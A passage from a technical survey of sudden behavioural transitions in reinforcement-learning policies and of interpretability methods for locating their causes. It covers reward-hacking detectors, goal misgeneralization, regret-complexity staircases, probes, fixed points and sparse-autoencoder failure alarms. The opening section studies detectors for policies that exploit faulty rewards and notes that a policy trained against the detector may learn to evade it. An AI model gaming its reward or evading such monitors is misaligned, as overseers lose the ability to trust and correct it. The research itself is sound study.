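Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. They use two standard measures of distance between probability distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and take either the mean or the range of the distances over the run. The scores below are the chance that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher value than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

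| Faulty reward | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Junction, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Junction, speed instead of journey time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
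| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scores below 60% on at least one task. The approach itself is weak because a policy can also differ from the trusted one by being better. In the epidemic task, the range scores much higher than the mean, perhaps because larger networks differ mainly in imposing restrictions early, which affects only a few days of each run. The scores are also rough, because 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to compare, so a single pair changes the score by almost 5 points.

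Such a detector can flag a policy only after someone has trained it, and can't predict at what network size the next transition will occur. Pan and colleagues also warn that if engineers train a policy to satisfy the detector, the policy may learn to evade it. They conclude that extrapolating from smaller networks is not enough to ensure safety, and call for interpretability methods that could identify new behaviour before it dominates.

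### Rare levels that separate two goals

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and in training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Running to the corner then earns almost as much reward as running to the cheese. If the trained mouse still runs skilfully to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, this is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal its designers did not intend.

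Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied α, the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. They first proved that training can produce a policy with the wrong goal when α is small enough. If the return in any level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that seeks the corner loses nothing when the cheese is there and at most 1 when it isn't, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training gets only within ε of the best possible return, and α is no larger than ε, it can therefore end with a corner-seeker. For example, when ε is 0.02 and 1% of levels separate the goals, the objective doesn't rule one out. The proof shows that this outcome is possible but not how often it will happen, since that depends on which solutions training tends to find.

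The experiments used three maze games and values of α from 0.001% to 10%, plus 0 and 100%. Cheese in the Corner used the training method just described. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the wrong goal is to reach the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests. Training levels usually have few keys and many chests, so a mouse that learns to value keys in themselves will waste time collecting them when keys are plentiful. The experiments then tested each trained policy on 256 levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one.

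With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the wrong goal persisted until α reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, but only until about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The policies still did well on the usual levels, so they had not failed to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues in the game CoinRun, where an α of 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, although nobody tested smaller nonzero values.

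Whether these transitions are sharp depends partly on the axis. A rise between 1% and 10% spans a quarter of a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 10%, but only 9% of a linear axis from 0 to 100%. In Cheese in the Corner, the change looks gradual within individual networks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one of their eight seeds for each condition, moved the cheese around a fixed maze, and found that the mouse could reach it in more places when α was larger. Each position could still have its own sharp threshold. For the other two games, they locate a threshold in the average over seeds, which could rise gradually even if each network switched abruptly.

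The proof suggests that more thorough training should lower the threshold, because a smaller ε means a policy can lose less return by pursuing the wrong goal. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training made the policies only slightly more robust. Changing which levels the policy trains on had a larger effect. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that search for levels with high regret, meaning the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own, and train on those levels more often. A policy that heads for the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods train it more often on the levels that can correct it.

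In Cheese in the Corner, every such method produced policies that pursued the right goal at an α of 1%, where ordinary training failed. The most flexible method was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%, when given the best achievable return for each level. When it estimated that return from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The successes are good evidence that the rarity of informative levels causes the transition, because making those levels more common during training moves the threshold.

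### Motors that sometimes run backwards

Some training mixtures include conditions that require opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee et al., 2026) introduces control tasks in which a hidden setting can reverse the effect of every motor. In its version of cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the pole's length also varies. A policy can often handle different pole lengths with a compromise, but there is no useful compromise between pushing left and pushing right.

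Training on a mixture of conditions can lead to either a sharp or a gradual transition, depending on the reward. For example, suppose a policy without memory chooses an action $a$ between −1 and 1, and the motor runs backwards in a share $p$ of episodes. If the reward is $a$ normally and $-a$ when the motor is reversed, the expected reward is $(1-2p)a$, so the best action jumps from 1 to −1 as $p$ passes 50%. If the reward is instead minus the squared distance from the correct action, which is 1 normally and −1 when the motor is reversed, the best action is $1-2p$, which changes smoothly. A policy that can tell from recent movements which way the motor runs can succeed at any $p$.

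Benad and colleagues mainly compared training methods, training each policy on 20 settings and using 10 seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, policies with no information about the setting averaged 0.71 on tasks where one strategy can work in every setting, but 0.41 on tasks where no single strategy can. A method that infers the setting from recent experience and uses it to adjust some of the policy's weights scored 0.76 on the first kind of task and 0.80 on the second.

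They also examined how this method represents the setting, as a vector of eight numbers. In a task with reversible motors and varying mass, the vectors for normal and reversed motors stayed apart, while those for different masses lay close together. The network therefore distinguished motor direction, which calls for opposite actions when reversed, more clearly than mass, which hardly changes what to do. This suggests looking in the representation for the source of a switch between strategies, although the comparison does not track how the representation changes across a threshold.

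### Regret falls as complexity rises

Training time can also be the varied parameter, with each point a checkpoint of the same network. Some networks learn in steps, with long plateaus between sudden improvements. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) explains these steps as the result of a trade-off between regret and complexity.

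They used a simpler version of Cheese in the Corner, an open square of 11 by 11 cells with no inner walls. In a share α of episodes the cheese can be anywhere, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly:

$$G(w) = R_{\max} - R(w),$$

where $R(w)$ is the expected return of a network with weights $w$ and $R_{\max}$ is the best possible return.

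In a typical run with an α of 0.6, the mouse first learned to move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then learned to head for the corner without wasting moves, and to pass through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese. Regret stayed nearly flat during each stage and fell quickly between stages. If training had stopped during the second stage, the mouse would still have been heading for the corner.

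Complexity here means the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep the policy's performance. The nearby weight settings that raise a solution's regret by less than a small amount $e$ occupy a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to $e^{\lambda}$ as $e$ shrinks. If regret rises as $w^2$ with a single weight $w$, that weight must lie within $\sqrt{e}$ of its best value, so λ is 1/2. If regret rises as $w^4$, the weight can lie anywhere within the wider range $e^{1/4}$, so λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect regret adds nothing to λ, while ten weights that each add their own $w^2$ term to regret give a λ of 5. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many nearby weight settings work almost equally well.

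For large networks, researchers have to estimate λ. Elliott and colleagues let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, with a pull towards low regret, and measured how much the regret rose on average. A larger rise gives a higher estimate of λ.

Their theory concerns an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every weight setting and updates it after each episode. After $n$ episodes, the probability of the region around a solution depends mainly on a quantity called the free energy,

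$$F = nG + \lambda \ln n,$$

and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The cost of regret grows in proportion to $n$, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm. A simple solution can therefore win early on, while a complex one with lower regret wins later.

Suppose a simple solution has a regret of 0.3 and a λ of 30, and a complex one has a regret of 0.2 and a λ of 130. Their free energies are equal when

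$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{130-30}{0.3-0.2} = 1000,$$

which gives about 9,100 episodes. The switch is very abrupt, because probability depends exponentially on free energy. The odds go from 20 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 20 to 1 against it within about 70 episodes. A smooth change in the balance between two costs can thus produce a sudden change of policy.

If real training behaves similarly, regret should step down at each transition while λ steps up. Elliott and colleagues found this pattern, which they call opposing staircases. In 25 networks trained with an α of 0.6, the estimated λ averaged 28 (standard deviation 6) in the first stage, 126 (47) in the second and 329 (85) in the third. It then fell gradually within the last stage, although the policy hardly changed. The network was evidently still reorganising how it produced the same behaviour, which a plot of return alone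 would not show.

They also trained networks from 14 or 15 seeds for each of 12 combinations of α and the discount factor γ. All networks reached the first stage early. Networks trained with a higher γ took longer to reach the second stage, and some skipped it. No network showed the second stage when γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7.

The effect of γ is plausible because a learner with a high γ gains little from moving efficiently to the corner. From a cell five to the right of the corner and five below it, the shortest route takes 10 steps, while moving up or left at random takes about 12.5 on average. The shortest route is worth about 0.05 more if γ is 0.97, but only about 0.02 more if γ is 0.99. With a high γ, the learner may therefore learn to find the cheese before this small gain affects its behavior.

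The same theory could explain why goal misgeneralization has a threshold in the training mix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a policy that ignores the cheese loses 0.5 whenever the cheese is away from the corner, and that seeking it properly raises λ by 200. The idealised learner then switches after about 43,000 episodes if α is 10%, but only after about 527,000 if α is 1%. If every network trains for 100,000 episodes, those with a high α will have switched and those with a low α will not, so a gradual change in switching time would appear as a threshold in α. Elliott and colleagues tested only values of α from 0.4 to 0.7, so this idea still needs to be tested at much lower values.

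Several gaps remain between the theory and the experiments. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of weights step by step, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how this relates to the idealised learner. Their main theorem also assumes that no episode can beat the best expected return from its starting point, which is false in many random environments because an episode can be lucky. The rise in λ is only correlated with the network's switch to a better policy, since such a policy could need more precise weights whatever caused the switch. λ also measures how complex a solution is without identifying what the network computes. Elliott and colleagues suggest measuring λ separately for parts of a network, or using related quantities called susceptibilities, to locate the structure that develops at each stage.

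### A robot arm whose activity reorganises

In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of a network controlling a soft robot arm as its performance suddenly improved. They built the arm with artificial muscles that contract when an electric current heats them. A recurrent network with 512 units controls the current. They trained the network in simulation to reach as many target points as possible within a fixed time, and compared its activations at different stages of training.

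Around episode 2,000, the arm went from missing its targets to reaching them accurately, and after that it improved only slowly. At about the same time, the network's activity became much less sparse, and its two main directions of variation came to account for much more of the total variation. Chen and colleagues also found that the activity, when projected onto a suitable plane, began to follow steady spirals, a pattern neuroscientists also observe in the motor cortex of monkeys. The main direction of activity during the first 1.2 seconds of a reach became almost perpendicular to the main direction afterwards, as if the network had separated preparing a movement from carrying it out.

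The transition occurred with every combination of sensors tested and in networks with different starting weights, though not always at exactly the same episode, so it doesn't depend on a particular random seed. But finding that several things changed at the same time does not show which of them made the arm more accurate.

Feedforward networks, which have no memory, also improved suddenly, but their activity rotated much less and they ended up less accurate. Strong rotation is therefore not necessary for a sudden improvement, although it may help a network reach high accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested the role of rotation in trained recurrent networks by cutting the output connections of the units that contributed most to it. This increased the arm's errors more than cutting connections at random did. The result is evidence that these units matter for accurate reaching after training, but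 it doesn't explain why performance jumped near episode 2,000.

The change in activity could be a consequence of the better movements. In a closed loop, an arm that reaches its targets receives different observations from one that misses them, and these produce different activations. Researchers could check this by feeding the same recorded observations to checkpoints from before and after the transition, so that any difference in activity would come from the weights.

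The task may also contribute to the sudden improvement. When the arm reaches a target, it immediately gets a new one, but when it misses, it keeps trying for the same one until time runs out. A little more accuracy therefore brings more successes and more varied practice, which could speed up further learning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transition comes from an interaction between the network and the mechanics of the arm, and leave the detailed mechanism for later work.

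### Counting successes before training

If early successes lead to further learning, it might be possible to predict which networks will improve. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, found a count that predicts improvement in small language models playing a text game. The player must open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in about 5% of games the lock has changed and only the hammer works.

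A key can fail even if the lock has not changed. After one failure, the probability that the lock has changed is 21%, and after two it is 57%. If the next attempt is the last, the hammer is the better choice once this probability exceeds 44%, so an ideal player switches to the hammer after two failures. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues first trained language models from scratch on 9 million games played by a program, which let them control how often the games included a timely switch. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning.

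Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive when they had already seen many timely switches from the key to the hammer. For a lock that changes in 5% of games, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure and rose from 56% to 77% after two. But when at most 1 in 232 of the decisions they had seen after two failures was a switch, no model learned to switch in any of 90 training runs. Training made switching rarer, because the key still won most games and so kept earning rewards.

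Successes matter because the training method judges each attempt only against the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. If one of four attempts wins, its reward exceeds the average by 0.75 and the other three fall short by 0.25. If all four fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The model can therefore learn to use the hammer from a group only if at least one attempt uses it and wins.

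Before reinforcement learning starts, it is possible to estimate how many such groups a run will contain. If $q_i$ is the probability that one attempt at problem $i$ switches in time and wins, $N$ is the number of attempts in a group, and each problem appears $r$ times, the expected number is

$$D = \sum_i r\left[1 - (1-q_i)^N\right].$$

Across 400 runs, half of the runs learned to switch when $D$ was about 35. About one in ten did so when it was 10, and nine in ten when it was 80. Rewritten in a simpler form, the fitted curve is approximately

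$$P = 1 - e^{-(D/45)^{1.5}}.$$

The probability of success thus rises gradually over an eightfold increase in $D$, but most runs are all or nothing. There were nine pairs of obstacle and tool, such as the chest and key. In a set of 210 runs, the model learned to switch for none of the pairs in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19.

The number of groups also explains why the number of attempts is a poor predictor of success. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, a run covers only 400 problems. The lock has changed in about 20 of these, so $D$ cannot exceed about 20 and the chance of success is at most about one in four. Only 1 of 10 such runs learned to switch, compared with 9 of 10 with the same number of attempts in groups of 4 or 16. When the same 400 problems appeared eight times each, all 10 runs succeeded.

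The exponent of 1.5 suggests that successes build on one another. It would be 1 if each successful group had the same small, independent chance of setting off the change. Splitting the same budget into more runs from the same starting model also made success less common. At least one run succeeded for 9 of 10 seeds with one run, 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. Splitting would have made no difference if the chances were independent, so restarting seems to discard progress that does not yet show in the model's behaviour.

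A behaviour that training appears unable to discover may therefore just need more training. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave the models with 1 timely switch in 232 decisions four or eight times the usual training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, almost exactly the predicted 15.1. The rule held when they changed the training recipe in twelve ways, over 910 runs, but the threshold moved. With a lower learning rate, for instance, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. The number needed was about the same for models with 1.3 million and 85 million weights. The figure of 35 is specific to this game and recipe. They tried to extend the result to OLMo-3-7B, a much larger language model, but stopped because it could not yet play whole games reliably.

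Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that all nine tool pairs depend on a shared mechanism for trying the other tool after a failure. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one pair during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that pair rose by 93 percentage points. This is hard to explain if the model learns each pair separately. But the researchers did not look inside the models, and they can't tell from behaviour alone whether one component produces all nine changes or several components change together.

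## Finding candidate structure in activations

Once engineers have located a threshold, they can record a network's activations on both sides of it and look for differences. These differences can only suggest which components cause the transition. To confirm that a component is a cause, engineers have to change its activations and check whether the behaviour changes too. Such tests are slow and a network may have thousands of units, so it helps to start with a short list of likely candidates.

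### Subtracting average activations

The simplest method is to subtract one average from another. For the invented robot, which carries 13 kg safely and collapses at 14 kg, the steps would be:

1. Run the robot 100 times at each load. Record one layer's activations at the same point in every run, such as the start of the second stride, when nearly all the robots are still upright.
2. Average the 100 vectors for each load and subtract: $d = \bar h_{14} - \bar h_{13}$.
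3. Repeat the subtraction for neighbouring loads away from the threshold, such as 11 and 12 kg.
4. Make new runs at 13 and 14 kg and check that their activations also differ along $d$.

The new runs help avoid mistaking noise for an effect of the load. Suppose the layer has 512 units, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 runs per load, the typical error in each unit's mean difference is 0.14. Even if the load has no effect, these errors add up to a vector of length 3.2 over the 512 units. New runs would not differ along that vector on average.

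The other pairs of loads show whether the change at the threshold is unusual. A unit that averages 0.30 at 11 kg, 0.35 at 12, 0.40 at 13 and 0.45 at 14 probably just tracks the load. A unit that goes from 0.40 to 0.90 between 13 and 14 kg is a better candidate. The steady unit could still matter if a later layer responds abruptly once the unit passes 0.42, which is a reason to find the first layer where the change is out of proportion to the load.

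### When the observations change too

A unit whose activation jumps at the threshold may not help cause the collapse. At 14 kg the robot's knees fold and its body pitches forward, which changes the sensor readings the network receives. A unit that only copied the tilt sensor, and had no effect on any other unit, would still show a large difference in activation. This confound arises because the network's actions change its later inputs, which does not happen in studies of image classifiers.

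Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with simulated agents that learn to find a hidden target in a maze. A pink wall blocks a shortcut in some episodes and is absent in others. Liu and Borisyuk recorded the 64 units of the network's recurrent layer before the agent entered the final corridor, and compared episodes in which it then took the shortcut with those in which it took the long way round. The two groups of activations moved further apart as training went on, as if the network were learning to encode a planned route.

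But a fully trained agent takes the shortcut whenever it is open, so it sees the pink wall only on the long route, whereas a half-trained agent often takes the long route even when the wall is gone. The activations could have moved apart simply because the views on the two routes became more different. To control for this, Liu and Borisyuk also measured the separation on prescribed trajectories with the shortcut always open, and they conclude that the encoding of the route does not depend on seeing the wall.

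The general remedy is to record the observations from one run and replay them in the same order to each network being compared, ignoring the actions it outputs. Any difference in activations must then come from the weights or the starting hidden state. This works well for separately trained networks and for checkpoints of one network, such as those from before and after the soft robot arm's sudden improvement.

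Replay is less informative about a single frozen network. If nothing in the network is random, its activations depend only on its starting hidden state and the observations so far. The same recording produces the same activations whether the box on the robot's back weighs 13 or 14 kg, so any difference in activations between the two loads has to come through the sensors. Replay can still narrow down which sensor matters. Researchers could take a recording made at 13 kg, swap in the knee angles from a run at 14 kg, and see which activations change. If the varied parameter is an input, such as the commanded speed, they can change only the command in the recording.

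Such edited recordings may contain combinations of readings that no real robot would produce. Even an unedited recording can be inconsistent with the network's commands, for example by showing a short stride just after the network commanded a long one. Replay also breaks the closed loop, so it cannot reproduce bifurcations that exist only in the loop, like those of the simulated swing.

### Probes and their controls

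Subtracting averages shows that two groups differ, but not what the difference represents. Researchers who suspect that a layer represents a particular quantity can train a probe to predict it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations,

$$\hat y = v \cdot h + c,$$

where $h$ is the layer's activation vector, and the weights $v$ and the constant $c$ are chosen to make $\hat y$ as close as possible to the known value. For the robot, $y$ could be the load in kilograms. The training and test data should come from different runs. Activations a fiftieth of a second apart are almost identical, so a probe tested on moments from its own training runs would look better than it is.

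The engineers could then plot the probe's estimate against the true load. If the estimate rises steadily up to 13 kg and then levels off, the network may have stopped distinguishing heavier loads. The probe must be trained on loads from both sides of the threshold, because a probe trained only on loads up to 13 kg might extrapolate poorly to 14 kg. The engineers should also train a second probe on the raw sensor readings from the last few strides. If its estimates also level off at 13 kg, the readings themselves probably lack the information needed to distinguish heavier loads.

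A powerful enough probe can succeed by memorising its training data. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to detect this in probes of language models. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels, so it is informative only if it does much better on the real task than on the control. For a maze agent, the equivalent would be to give each maze cell a random label.

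A second control is to probe an untrained copy of the network, since even random weights pass on some information about the input. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used this control on π0.5, a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In the trained network, linear probes detected every labelled concept, such as whether the hand was holding an object. In the part of an untrained copy that produces the actions, a probe did no better than chance, so training had put the information there into a form that a linear probe could read.

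None of these controls shows that the network uses the information. A robot's hidden state could encode the load perfectly without that encoding affecting its stride.

### Searching for fixed points

In recurrent networks, researchers can look for states at which activity stops changing. An attractor that disappears as the load passes 13 kg would be a much more specific candidate than a difference between averages.

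Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, give a clear procedure. Let $F(h, o)$ be the hidden state that follows $h$ when the input is $o$. With the input held fixed, they minimise

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\lVert h - F(h,o)\rVert^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of units. The value of $q$ is zero at a fixed point and small wherever the state barely moves. They started the search from many hidden states that the network had visited in normal use, because a fixed point far from all of these would be irrelevant to its behaviour. They accepted every result with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, which gave about 500 points per network.

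Next they computed the Jacobian at each point. A disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows or shrinks with a time constant of $1/|\ln|\lambda||$ updates. Their networks classified written reviews as positive or negative, and in each network the fixed points lay close to a line. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way. In the network they describe in most detail, a disturbance along this line lasted about 1,000 words, while the average review was about 175 words long, so the position on the line could serve as a running total.

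The one-unit network from the discussion of bifurcations shows what the search would find at a threshold. With $w = 1.5$ and an input of $b = 0.20$, it finds three fixed points. Two are attractors, at −0.65 (slope 0.87) and 0.92 (slope 0.24), and the third, at −0.50 (slope 1.13), is the boundary between their basins. With $b = 0.22$, only the attractor at 0.92 is left. A search that starts near −0.65 now stops at about −0.59, where $q$ has a minimum of roughly $7 \times 10^{-5}$. A strict cut-off on $q$ rejects this point, even though the point marks the slow region left by the lost attractor. Such points should therefore be kept and reported with their $q$.

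Maheswaranathan and colleagues set the input to zero, which makes sense for text that contains neutral words. A policy always receives an observation, and the fixed points found depend on which observation the researchers hold fixed. For a walking robot, no single observation is typical. Researchers can instead replay a whole stride of observations and treat the stride as a single update. A fixed point of that update is a cycle that repeats with every stride. Even then, the search covers only the network and leaves out the body it controls. The two-task agent of Candadai and Izquierdo had a single fixed point for each input and never reached it during a run.

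Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, applied a similar search to policies. Their agent has to find a reward in a square room but can see only the eight cells around it. They first trained the internal connections of one group of networks to output the agent's position, and those of another to output the last wall it had met, as the agent moved at random. A third group kept random internal connections. Reinforcement learning on the task then adjusted only the output weights.

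Xu and Barak mapped one typical network from each group by letting recorded hidden states relax until they almost stopped moving, at what are called slow points. In the network trained on position, the slow points formed a smooth surface, or something more like four surfaces, one for each wall the agent might have met last. Neighbouring points stood for neighbouring places in the room. The network trained on walls had four separate slow points, one per wall, and no map of positions. The random network had no slow points and relied on a brief memory of the last wall.

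These structures matched each group's strengths. Networks trained on position handled obstacles better, and those trained on walls handled a stretched room better. The search was too slow to repeat on every network, so for the rest Xu and Barak measured how much of the variation in the hidden state was explained by position and how much by the last wall. Both measures correlated with performance across the tasks, but Xu and Barak compared whole tasks and did not look for a threshold. Stretching the room one cell at a time would show whether a policy with a map of positions fails gradually or all at once, and whether its slow points change at the same room size.

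### Sorting states into phases

A change of strategy may alter the order of a robot's movements, which an average over the whole run would hide. Clustering can recover this order without anyone defining the movements beforehand.

Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, analysed HalfCheetah, a standard simulated runner with one front and one rear leg. They took 5,000 time steps from one trained policy, each described by 17 numbers such as joint angles and speeds. They compressed these to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, and grouped nearby points into clusters. To choose the number of clusters, they tried every value from 2 to 20 and picked the one that made the next cluster most predictable from the current one. Their measure of unpredictability was the conditional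 entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij} \ln p_{ij},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time steps in cluster $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the next step is in cluster $j$. It is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next one.

The lowest value came with ten clusters, most of which last only one time step per visit. Nine of them have a usual successor, which follows more than 70% of the time. The tenth, an airborne phase, was followed 276 times by the start of a short cycle of six phases and 244 times by four extra phases in which the runner leans back, lands on its rear leg and jumps again.

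To explain this branch, Yasui and colleagues fitted simple models that predict the policy's actions from the 17 variables, with separate models for the two outcomes. The body's pitching speed mattered more in the model for the longer cycle. They conclude that the policy switches according to this speed, but the evidence also fits a less interesting explanation. The policy has no memory, so if neither the policy nor the simulator adds noise, the current state fully determines the next. In that case, the branch means only that the airborne cluster contains two kinds of state, which may already have differed when the runner left the ground.

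The clusters also describe the runner's body rather than its network, because none of the 17 variables is an activation. The same procedure works on activations, and Liu and Borisyuk used a similar one on their maze agents. In well-trained networks, activation clusters often corresponded to different parts of a route, and the long route and the shortcut often fell into separate clusters.

Yasui and colleagues did not vary any setting, so their study does not examine a transition. To apply the method to a transition, researchers could pool states from both sides of the threshold, cluster them, and count how often each phase follows each other phase at each setting. If the runner took the longer cycle in 5% of strides at one commanded speed and in 90% at the next, the airborne phase would be the place to compare activations.

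### Sparse autoencoder features before a failure

Probes require researchers to name a quantity in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions $d_i$, called features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0.$$

Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a gripper about to close. Two studies from 2026 looked for features that become active when a robot is going to fail.

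In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) studied OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion weights that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, and about half of the attempts succeeded. At each time step, a simple model predicted failure from the average activity of 2,048 features over the previous 40 steps.

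A warning is useful only if something can still be done about it. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored the simulator to saved moments in each failed attempt and let the policy try again four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the moment after which at most 10% of these retries succeeded. Raising the probability of failure that triggers an alarm reduces the false alarms, but also reduces the number of failures caught in time:

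| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median lead time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

About half of these attempts fail, so the middle setting may sound more usable than it would be on a more reliable robot. With a robot that fails 5% of the time, the same rates would give about nine false alarms for every useful one.

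It is also unclear how much the model detects beyond which task is being attempted. In random pairs of one failed and one successful attempt, it scored the failed one higher 71% of the time before the point of no return (95% interval 62% to 79%). But OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, so ranking all 500 attempts by their task's success rate alone would be right about 70% of the time. The model could identify the task from the camera images, and the baseline that Rogers and colleagues used can't rule this out because it takes no input. Comparing attempts at the same task would show whether the model detects anything more.

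The same problem affects some individual features. For each of four features, 29 of the 30 attempts with the strongest activity failed. For three of these features, all 30 attempts came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. Because 88% of attempts at that task fail, 30 random attempts would include about 26 failures. The fourth feature is more convincing because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. Its activity rose when the arm reached an object and then stayed almost still beside it. Rogers and colleagues describe such features as markers of failure, not causes.

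Ahmed and colleagues first tried to give the features reliable names. They named a feature only if a recorded fact, such as "the gripper closes next", was true nearly every time the feature was active, and they counted the name as valid only if it still held in new attempts. On OpenVLA, the controls, which used shuffled labels and random directions, produced no valid names, and neither did an untrained copy of the policy. They then used an alarm triggered by unusual patterns among the named features. In simulation with π0.5, it caught 99% of failures and gave a false alarm in 3% of successful attempts. A similar alarm based on all the activations caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%.

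These rates look far better than those of Rogers and colleagues, but the alarm's task is easier because Ahmed and colleagues trained it on moments after a failure had begun. They defined the start of a failure as the robot dropping the object for the last time or falling well behind successful attempts. With π0.5, the alarm sounded a median of 10 steps after that point, and with OpenVLA, only 7% to 21% of alarms sounded before it. On a physical robot, their best alarm detected 8 of 11 failures in a task with a stove, a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after the failure, so the alarm probably sounded as the failure happened.

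Because the alarm adds up contributions from named features, it also suggests a reason for each failure, such as that the policy selected a gripper-closing action before it had registered the bowl as within reach. These reasons need checking, since the written diagnosis named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA attempts. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their list of concepts.

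Features that change abruptly are natural candidates for explaining a sharp transition. To find such features, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, locate key moments from the path of the robot's hand alone. They then rank each feature by how closely its activity around those moments resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. They subtract the feature's average activity first, so constant strong activity does not raise its rank. Researchers could apply the same ranking around the moment when a robot changes gait.

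Jin and colleagues also found that the features can leave out something the policy needs. When they replaced the activations in OpenVLA's first layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which captured 91% of their variation, the success rate fell from 68% to zero. It also fell to zero in a middle layer, where the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation. π0.5's success rate stayed above 95% in every layer tested. They suggest that OpenVLA is fragile because it chooses each movement from a fixed set of options, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors then compound. In a policy like OpenVLA, the cause of a transition could easily lie in what the features miss.

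### Susceptibilities

Activations show how a network responds to an observation. A susceptibility measures how the complexity of one component of a network, such as a layer, changes when the training problem changes slightly. The component's complexity is measured by the local learning coefficient of its own weights.

In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to their simulated mouse, which first moves up or left at random, then learns to head for the corner, and finally learns to go to the cheese. They asked what would happen to each of six components if one starting arrangement of mouse and cheese became slightly more common. They didn't have to retrain the network to find out. As in their estimates of the local learning coefficient, they let the weights wander, and they recorded two quantities at each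 point, the rise in regret caused by component $C$'s weights, $\phi_C$, and the regret from arrangement $s$ minus the average regret, $G_s - G$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi_C(s) = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi_C,\; G_s - G).$$

For example, suppose a component has a single weight with error $w$, and the regret is $w^2$ on average but $3w^2$ in one arrangement. If that arrangement becomes one percentage point more common, the average regret becomes $1.02w^2$. This keeps $w$ closer to its best value, so its typical contribution to regret falls by about 2%, and the susceptibility is negative. The susceptibility is positive for an arrangement in which $w$ doesn't affect the regret.

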